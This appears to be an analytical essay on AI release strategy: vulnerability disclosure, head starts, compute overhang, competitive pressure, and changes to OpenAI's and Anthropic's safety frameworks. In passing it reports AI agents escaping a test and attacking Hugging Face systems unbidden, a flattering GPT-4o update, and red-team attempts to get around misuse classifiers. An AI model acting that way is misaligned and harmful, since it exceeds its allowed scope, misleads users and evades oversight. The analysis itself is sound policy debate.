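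Glasswing accounts for a small part of the software flaws reported in 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November. CVE.ICU, which keeps a separate count, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to people searching for flaws with AI. VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the year's entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

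According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. The total number of flaws has doubled, so if the share was the same in both years, attackers exploited roughly 700 of the flaws catalogued in 2025 and have already exploited about 1,400 of those from 2026. Defenders have to find those 1,400 among 100,000, so Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises them to set priorities by evidence of exploitation and by how much harm an attack would do them, as well as by severity.

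Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the head start worked, since the aim was to have the flaws repaired before anyone attacked them. Or it may be too early to tell, because thousands of the reported flaws are still secret. We can't determine from the exploitation figures which explanation is right.

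### How long the head start lasted

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would release a model with similar abilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No earlier model had completed it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the institute's hardest short tasks, and Mythos Preview 68.6%.

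Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and nobody was defending the simulated network. In a later round, the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same simulation six times out of ten. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation three times. Anthropic's model was therefore probably still ahead, though its lead was much less than six months.

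GPT-5.5 was already on general release, as Willison (2026) pointed out. But OpenAI had strictly limited what the public version would do, and gave versions with fewer limits only to defenders it had vetted. A rival with similar abilities did not end the defenders' head start, provided those limits held. Open-weight models were a greater threat to it, because their developers can't enforce any limits.

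On 2 June Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic, open models had caught up by September, about three months after the forecast. It is not yet known whether many companies will have such models by June 2027, but an attacker needs only one set of published weights, so the danger came sooner than forecast. Counted to September, the head start lasted about five months, less than two of the 90-day windows that maintainers normally get.

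### A public version after nine weeks

Anthropic did not hold the model back for long either. On 22 May and 2 June it wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. On 9 June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* announced that its safeguards were now strong enough. Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, went on sale to everyone that day, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release.

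The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. They also screen for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release Fable sooner, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to help detect attacks spread over many requests.

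Anthropic reported that outside testers it paid to look for weaknesses spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief first test, and Anthropic conceded that it is probably impossible to rule out such methods. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could step in before anyone used them widely. The company had been working on these safeguards for months, so its change of position within a week doesn't prove haste. But the posts of May and June set no standard in advance for the safeguards, and outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from better safeguards and how much from a new judgement of what was good enough.

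Glasswing's partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Everyone could use the model's general abilities, but only these partners could use its full skill with security flaws. This arrangement has lasted, apart from a suspension that the US government ordered in June. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current version of the restricted model as available only to vetted organisations.

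The split also kept the strongest tool from honest people outside the selected group. If a volunteer asked Fable 5 to look for flaws in his own project, Opus 4.8 might answer instead, because the same request could help an attacker. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a partial workaround, which let business customers have Mythos 5 scan their code through Anthropic's security product. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that these customers see what the model finds but can't give it instructions directly.

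### Who got the time

The launch partners Anthropic named are American, and most are very large. A good argument for starting with them is that a fix to Microsoft or Apple software protects everyone who installs it. But when Anthropic widened the programme in June, it acknowledged that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the first group. Organisations in those industries that joined in June had missed eight weeks, about a third of the head start. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, which only about 200 organisations had received.

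Some of those left out benefited from the announcement alone. Anthropic reported that Glasswing had prompted many other organisations to check their code with models already on sale. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable. He has an interest in saying so, but governments and companies did take this capability seriously when almost nobody could try it, which counts against OpenAI's view that people need firsthand experience before they adapt.

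The head start worked as Anthropic intended for companies with security staff, at least those that have published results. Mozilla's 271 repairs reached users about five months before open models caught up. Volunteer projects would have benefited more from extra people to check reports and write patches than from a longer head start. They were receiving reports more than six times as fast as they could patch the flaws, so a few more months at the same rates would have lengthened their list of known, unrepaired flaws.

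Anthropic's later measures only partly address the shortage of maintainers' time. Its $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, consists of credits that pay for AI use, not for maintainers' time. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) advises that the scanning service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws. A project with one volunteer and a long backlog of reports doesn't fit that description, though its code may be just as widely used.

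## Does early release gain time or speed up the race?

The length of a head start depends on how fast AI advances, and releases may change that speed. OpenAI argued in 2023 that moving early would slow progress during the most dangerous period. Its critics replied that releases attract money and competitors, so everyone reaches that period sooner. Both could be right, because early releases might make progress more gradual and still bring the dangerous period sooner.

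### The overhang argument

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said many people at the company thought it would be safest if AGI arrived soon and AI then became far more powerful slowly. They also thought an early arrival would make slow progress afterwards more likely, "due to less of a compute overhang".

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that could advance AI. If developers stop training larger models for a few years while chips keep improving, the first developer to resume can put all the added computing power into one model, and nobody will have had experience with models of intermediate ability. If developers use each improvement as it comes, models get better in smaller steps.

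In a forum discussion of *Against Argument from Overhang Risk*, one participant imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, releases three new generations, each four times as good as the last. A billion dollars would then buy 64 times as much computing power as before. These assumptions favor the overhang argument, because Nvidia's chips of that type have come out about two years apart. Three years would therefore bring one or two generations, and a billion dollars would buy four or 16 times as much computing power. The fourfold figure also describes how well a chip runs a model, and performance in training may not improve as much.

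Ideas can accumulate too. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind OpenAI's plan. In his reconstruction, if researchers find the most efficient methods now, computing power becomes the main limit on progress, and it grows slowly and visibly because giant computers are expensive and hard to hide. If they don't, a future AI might find those methods and improve itself suddenly, before anyone noticed. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that research on methods is harder to monitor than chips are, so any computing power that escapes a restriction becomes more powerful as the methods improve. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, favours restraint on the whole and lists overhangs among the ways it could backfire.

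The overhang argument supports building systems early, but a developer can build them without releasing them. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay from a group that studies the course of AI progress, notes that a laboratory that stops only its releases can still learn from training how to make more powerful models. Secrecy creates a different overhang, a gap between what the laboratory has and what the public has seen. Early release reduces that gap, whatever happens to the supply of chips.

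### When would a pause backfire?

AI Impacts argues that a pause in training can cause a jump only if the restriction ends suddenly (or someone evades it) and developers can catch up to where they would otherwise have been. Nobody knows how much they could catch up. The possibilities range from recovering all the lost progress at once to resuming at the old pace.

Invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Suppose the computing power used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, and models become dangerous when they use 256 times as much as today's.

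| What developers do | Sudden jump | Years until the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | None | 4 |
| Stop for two years while usable computing power still grows fourfold a year | 16 times | 4 |
| Stop for two years while it grows twofold a year | 4 times | 5 |
| Stop for two years while it does not grow | None | 6 |
| Never stop, but have less money, so that growth is only twofold a year | None | 8 |

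If computing power keeps accumulating at the full rate during a two-year pause in AI development, the pause doesn't delay the date when AI becomes dangerous, and it adds a jump in capabilities along the way, which is what OpenAI feared. If no computing power accumulates, the pause gains two years and causes no jump. The largest gain comes from less money flowing into the field, without any pause. Critics of early release think OpenAI gave up this slower path.

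AI Impacts considers full catch-up unrealistic, partly because a developer learns from each training run how to do a larger one. Progress also leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, and produce data on how people use them. Most of these benefits come from public releases. The overhang argument is therefore weaker if releases fund the growth in computing power than if computing power would grow anyway.

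A gradual restriction would also avoid much of the danger. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises slowly, much like the caps in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, instead of one that is lifted all at once on a set date. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, but is more favorable to "pacing", which means choosing how fast development goes. The risk of a jump is a reason to end a slowdown carefully, and it is an argument against slowing down only if a careful end is impossible.

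### Have other technologies had an overhang?

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a steady trend was interrupted by an outside event, such as a war or a ban, and rapid growth then brought progress back to the trend. The search found no good example.

The land speed record came closest. The Second World War stopped record-breaking in 1939, and significant progress did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to the old trend.

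Several things may prevent an overhang. Governments rarely lift a restriction completely. American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them the following year under strict guidelines. Investors and skilled workers also move elsewhere during a ban. A long pause may also slow the improvement of chips. Fast cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI developers are among the chip makers' biggest customers. If they stopped buying, chip makers would have less reason to improve chips for AI.

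A reader of the essay objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will get cheaper anyway. That is a fair reason not to rule out an overhang for AI. The search still shifts the burden of proof to OpenAI, which treats rapid catch-up as likely even though the history of other technologies offers little support for that.

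OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon weakened the argument himself. The Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. One per cent of that sum would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), Lovely pointed out that more computing power would increase the overhang Altman had claimed to worry about. The plan is hard to reconcile with wanting AI capabilities to rise slowly. Even if chips in constant use are not an overhang, as a defender could argue, many more chips would give the first highly capable AI much more to run on.

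### What followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several companies launched products or announced investments within four months, though most of that work had begun before the release.

| Date in 2023 | What happened | What existed before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI | Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019 |
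| 6 February | Google announced its chatbot, Bard | Google had shown the underlying model, LaMDA, in 2021 |
| 7 February | Microsoft presented the Bing chatbot | Microsoft had been testing it since the previous summer |
| By 8 March | Anthropic had begun deploying Claude | Anthropic had trained the first version in spring 2022 |
| 14 March | OpenAI released GPT-4 | GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 |

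Chatbots built on large language models would almost certainly have reached the public without ChatGPT, perhaps only months later. ChatGPT's success showed Google and others that huge numbers of people wanted such a product, which gave them a reason to release what they had and spend more on the next model. ChatGPT probably brought forward launch dates and investment, but it is much less clear how much sooner it led to more capable models.

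The chip market shows the same difficulty in separating ChatGPT's effect from growth that was already under way. By May 2023 chips were so scarce that Elon Musk called them "considerably harder to get than drugs", as Lovely recalls, and Nvidia's value passed $1 trillion that summer. But the computing power used to train AI had grown about a hundred-millionfold since 2010, or nearly fourfold a year on average, and most of that period was before ChatGPT.

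Money mattered less in the early years, though, because the sums were small. Amodei recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) that when he first measured the trend, a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, which an academic grant could cover. By 2025 developers were approaching $10 billion. He said the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, but spending was rising about tenfold because smarter models are worth more to customers. Few investors would put up billions without some evidence of customers, so a trend that began without public products could have come to depend on them. In that case, ChatGPT's main effect was to keep the growth going, which would not appear as a change in the graph's slope.

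### Two models that waited

Anthropic could have released Claude before ChatGPT appeared, but Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to "kick off a race". He thought the decision had real commercial costs. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company kept its first Claude for safety research and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

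Anthropic's delay did not prevent a race, since OpenAI started one. At best, it postponed the race by the months between when Anthropic could have released Claude and when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

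OpenAI also held GPT-4 back for more than six months, though some of the work it did in that time would have been needed anyway to turn a raw model into a useful product. In a passage that Willison quoted at the time, OpenAI said it had used the period to align GPT-4 with the help of lessons from ChatGPT. During the same months, it released ChatGPT, the weaker model that set off the rush. The delay of GPT-4 therefore did little to slow rivals, but it worked well by the standard of the engineering claim, because OpenAI had lessons from public use before it released the stronger model.

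### What the forecasters told OpenAI

OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's effect on the race before releasing it. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that competition will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gives this danger as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the release.

OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way the company sold access would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including a further delay of six months and a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI added that recent releases had shown the limits of quiet launches, particularly when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use. It did not name those releases, but ChatGPT fits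 the description, since OpenAI had presented it as a research preview.

According to a separate evaluation of international stability, GPT-4 would have its effect mainly by increasing demand for competing products in other countries.

These forecasts are the most direct evidence that OpenAI itself had reason to think releases might affect the race. The evidence is limited, though. The system card gives no figures for the size of any effect, does not state how many forecasters took part or which signs they forecast, and calls the method experimental. Skill in forecasting competitions may not carry over to a question with so few precedents. Nobody can check the prediction about a further delay either, because OpenAI released GPT-4 without one.

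Three weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote that future systems might need longer than six months, and that governments and developers would have to ensure that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". It evidently expected faster rivals to put pressure on a company that took longer on its own.

### "Burning timeline"

Alexander's essay states the acceleration objection most fully. He compares OpenAI with an oil company that keeps drilling while promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. He argues that even a harmless chatbot can do damage because it "burns timeline", using up years that researchers need to learn how to control AI. Forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031 in about a year, which left those researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters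 had overreacted. Their estimates could also have shifted because new models showed people how fast AI was already advancing, not because the models sped it up.

He also thought OpenAI was not following its own argument. A developer that wanted society to adjust gradually would release one system, then wait until people had adapted and researchers had learned all they could before releasing another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch Bing's chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 soon after. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of them.

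Alexander took seriously the best argument for speed, which is that giving up some time now can gain more valuable time later. Careful developers might build a lead and use it to slow down when models become dangerous. Fast progress might also bring an early accident, bad enough to alarm governments but well short of catastrophe. He answered that nobody had kept a lead. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so everyone had moved forward together. Leads have stayed short since, including Anthropic's with Mythos Preview.

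Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, objected to the plan in comments on a draft that Altman showed him before OpenAI published it. Soares did not expect a series of weak systems to smooth out the sharp changes he foresaw, or to help with problems that allow only one attempt. The draft described releasing weaker systems as a way to "avoid" one-attempt situations, which OpenAI changed to "minimize" in the published version. Soares also pointed out that researchers can learn from a model by studying its inner workings, without releasing it publicly. He wrote that if capabilities stopped advancing, researchers would have many years of useful safety work to do on existing models. He suspected that the plan was partly a rationalisation for carrying on with enjoyable work.

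Alexander objects that releases shorten the time available, while Soares objects that they do not help people use that time well. Evidence that releases barely speed up the race would answer Alexander's objection but not Soares's.

### Slow now, but not then?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow down but defended their earlier pace. He wrote that slowing in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to make later models safe felt to him like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability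 could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

This supports taking early steps and then slowing down near the end, similar to the argument about saving a lead that Alexander described three years earlier. AI Impacts also thinks time is most valuable near the dangerous level, when researchers can study powerful models and better understand what they are dealing with.

Researchers could still learn from the early models, however. Alignment researchers told Alexander in 2023 that they already had enough work and wanted to understand existing models before the next ones came. Anthropic itself had held Claude back in 2022 to do safety research on it. In March 2023 Anthropic listed sycophancy among the faults that had already appeared in AI systems, two years before an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Amodei's argument is stronger for dangers such as sustained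 deception, which researchers could hardly study in models incapable of it.

His question about how to use the time also applies mainly to researchers. Legislatures could have used the time too, since laws take long to pass. But many governments began paying attention to AI only because of ChatGPT, so a quieter 2023 might have given them extra time that they had less reason to use.

The greatest weakness in Amodei's argument is that it does not count the time lost through early releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the releases of 2022 and 2023 brought dangerous models five years closer, and that a slowdown now gains back two. That trade is worthwhile only if a year now is worth at least two and a half years then. Even so, developers could have gone slowly in 2023, reached today's models later, and still slowed down at that point. The chance to slow down now counts as a benefit of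 early speed only if early speed helped create it, by using up an overhang or by giving careful developers a lead they could keep. There is little evidence that it did either. If the early releases brought dangerous models only a few months closer, however, Amodei's argument largely holds.

The hope for an early warning has partly come true. Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. Alexander had hoped that such a warning would come five years before the real danger, because five months might be too short for a useful response. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months of his essay.

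The plan also requires companies to slow down when the time comes, and Alexander doubted that they would. Their leaders now say they should. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Pachocki, who wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer", and that he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. The first pauses offered have been short. Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using each record-setting model for capabilities research, an offer Häggström (2026) scorns in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

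In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland disputes how much time is needed. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. If he is right, gaining a year or two now will not be enough, and the years before 2026 were worth more than Amodei allows, at least for work that researchers could have done on weaker models.

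## Do commercial incentives decide when models are released?

A company that cared only about sales would also release its AI models in steps. It would offer each new model as soon as people would pay for it, let a few customers try it first, fix what they complained about, and spend the income on the next model. OpenAI recommends much the same routine for safety reasons. Critics object that outsiders cannot tell this strategy from ordinary product launches unless the company sometimes delays a release when doing so hurts its business.

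Suppose a developer finds a fault that will take eight weeks to repair, and expects a rival to launch a competing model in three. A developer that puts safety first would wait until week eight, while one that puts sales first would launch before week three without repairing the fault. If the repair took only two weeks, either developer could finish it and still launch before the rival, so outsiders couldn't infer the developer's priorities from the date. A long run of launches without such a conflict is therefore weak evidence about whether commercial incentives decide release dates.

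The objection has three versions, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that companies believe in gradual release because it suits them. The second is that they time launches in response to rivals' launches, not according to what they learned from the last release. The third is that they promise limits, then loosen them when a product is about to reach them.

### A convenient argument

In April 2026, the technology news site The Decoder said that Altman's *Our principles* also served as a rationale for OpenAI's business moves. Altman had presented a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and everyone having access to it, without mentioning the possibility of many competing providers. On his account, OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still present itself as spreading power.

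OpenAI has much to gain from arguments for gradual release. ThePrint, an Indian news site, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at roughly $40 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic, and both companies were preparing to go public. Investors in such companies want regular new products.

A company can profit from gradual release and still be right that it improves safety. For example, OpenAI's earnings have no bearing on whether faults in weak models resemble those in strong ones. Commercial incentives also don't fully explain the history. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no product to sell and more than a year before it let customers use GPT-3.

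A company's commercial motive matters more when readers have to take its word, as they do for most accounts of what it learned from its releases. This is a reason to discount claims nobody else can check, but not to dismiss the whole argument for gradual release.

A second defence is that revenue pays for safety work. Anthropic relies partly on this in its scaling policy, where it argues that responsible developers who stop while others continue would lose their ability to do safety research. But the same revenue pays for the chips and staff that make the next model more capable. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. That is the right quantity to track, but OpenAI gave no way to measure it. Without a measure, outsiders can't tell whether further sales make the world better prepared for dangerous models or only bring those models sooner.

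### Launch dates and rivals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said he would move up some of the company's releases in response. This is unusually direct evidence for the timing version of the objection, because Altman himself gave a rival's launch as the reason. He did not say which releases would move or what, if anything, OpenAI would leave out to make them earlier.

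In the same week, Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, said the laboratories were "stuck in a really bad equilibrium", in which even a laboratory that wants to be careful has to speed up because others can cut corners to catch up. His version of the objection doesn't assume that anyone is greedy or dishonest.

Competition can lead companies to release models before repairing their faults. Suppose two companies each have a model with a fault that takes a month to repair. If they launch at the same time, they split the market equally, but if one launches a month earlier, it takes 70%. If both wait, each gets half the market and users never encounter the fault. But each company would gain 20 percentage points by launching first and lose 20 by waiting while the other launched, so both launch immediately. Each still gets half the market, as it would have if both had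 waited, but users are exposed to the fault.

The best-known evidence on timing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time allowed for safety testing from months to days, as summarized in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which also draws on the Financial Times report, says testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One current tester called this reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Some researchers inside the company also said it no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

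When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times report, a spokesperson referred it to the company's new Preparedness Framework, the internal rules for testing models for severe dangers. OpenAI had published the framework four days after the Financial Times story. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needs tests that keep up. It says it has built a growing set of automated tests for this "faster cadence" and will continue to have experts examine models in depth.

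This is a reasonable answer for small updates. A company that has spent months testing a model does not need to repeat every test after a minor change, and a computer can put more questions to a model in a day than a team of people can in a month. OpenAI also did not spend all of GPT-4's six months on testing. But automated tests measure only what people think to measure. The GPT-4o update that flattered users, which OpenAI launched two weeks after the Financial Times report, had done well in such tests. OpenAI had also written in 2023 that future systems might need more than six months of work before release. Cutting testing to a few days is hard to reconcile with that forecast, even if the tests had become much faster.

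OpenAI faced competitive pressure again at the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) noted on 9 December that Altman had reportedly declared a "code red" the week before, to move more resources into improving ChatGPT as Google and others caught up. The same article quoted him saying that people needed "time to adapt" and that one could imagine OpenAI getting this wrong. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 two days later, and a Fortune headline described the launch as an attempt to silence concerns that the company was falling behind. These reports are stronger evidence that OpenAI was under pressure than that the pressure affected the release. OpenAI must have started training GPT-5.2 well before the code red, and might have released it on the same day anyway.

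The main evidence that commercial incentives do not always decide release dates is from August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its next model, and would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) notes that the company's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Eleven days later OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety, and that it expected its new safeguards to add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of its training.

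The wait did cost OpenAI something, at a time when Anthropic was ahead in revenue, but it was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and described the safeguards it would be released with. Astra was on the market within days, less than a month after OpenAI had announced the slowdown. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful that month, and a company guided only by such reasons might have waited a few weeks too. Its models had just broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, House Democrats were asking questions, and another accident shortly before a share sale could have been very expensive.

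### What became of the promised limits

OpenAI once took commercial pressure seriously enough to build safeguards against it into its corporate structure. In its 2023 plan for AGI, OpenAI said it capped its shareholders' returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophic. A non-profit governed the company and could override its commercial interests, even by cancelling what it owed shareholders.

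OpenAI replaced the cap on returns with ordinary shares in a restructuring completed in October 2025. Fortune (2026) described the non-profit as having ceded almost three-quarters of its control to private investors and employees. That fraction matches the shares the non-profit did not receive. The non-profit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, so its override formally remains. OpenAI also dropped the reference to safety from the mission statement in its tax filing, as Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies non-profit accountability, first noticed.

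OpenAI's reasoning in 2023 implies that removing the cap on investors' returns made a reckless release more tempting. The company may well have needed far more capital than investors would provide for a limited return, but that would confirm the objection, since it would mean that OpenAI removed the protection when keeping it became expensive.

#### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to harm, and it needs safeguards during development as well. A committee of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, under the oversight of a board committee.

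Under the disputed clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective.

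Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected the reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions. Adler was mostly happy to see an update, but he objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests for versions of a model that someone has trained further.

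Goldman and Kahn also report that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. This overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and the new rules also require safeguards to reduce risk. The clause about rivals is the more serious loosening. Its conditions are sensible, and OpenAI must announce any adjustment, which outsiders can watch for. But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and it is easy to be more protective than a rival with hardly any safeguards. As with the last stage of GPT-2's release, a comparison with what is already available can justify a long series of small reductions in protection.

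When Astra reached the Critical threshold sixteen months later, OpenAI applied the stricter rule and did not cite rivals' behaviour as a reason to relax it. But on 18 August it announced that it was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There are good reasons to revise a rule when a model first triggers it, but that is also when a company learns how much the rule costs its business.

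#### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made the most important change of this kind. Its earlier scaling policies committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the more demanding recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

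The company's reason is a collective-action problem, in which all parties would be better off if everyone held back, but none gains by holding back alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen and said it wanted to prepare for it.

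It still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
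| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's own table omits the last row, which covers the most important case. Leads in AI have been short, and a company rarely has strong evidence about how carefully its rivals work, so Anthropic has promised to wait mainly in circumstances that seldom occur. People who accept the collective-action argument will think this is honest, because a promise that the company would break under pressure protects nobody. Critics of the argument will point out that every developer can use it as an excuse by citing the others.

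Anthropic has both strengthened and weakened the policy since 2023, according to the policy's list of changes. It added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for AI that helps state weapons programmes, and it now has to publish regular risk reports, some of which outsiders must review. In October 2024, however, it raised the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models that reached the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard need not protect models against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

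Each explanation is plausible by itself. For example, Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model. But Anthropic made the May change when the rule was about to apply, and a company that finds flaws in its limits only at that point deserves less trust than one that finds them a year earlier.

Since February, Anthropic has acted more cautiously than it promised to. Six weeks after publishing the revised policy, it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's hacking ability, although none of the policy's thresholds concerns hacking. In November Amodei announced further steps the company was taking without waiting for its rivals. A looser policy therefore does not always lead to looser behaviour, but it does mean that outsiders can't point to a broken promise when the behaviour changes.

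#### A team that may or may not exist

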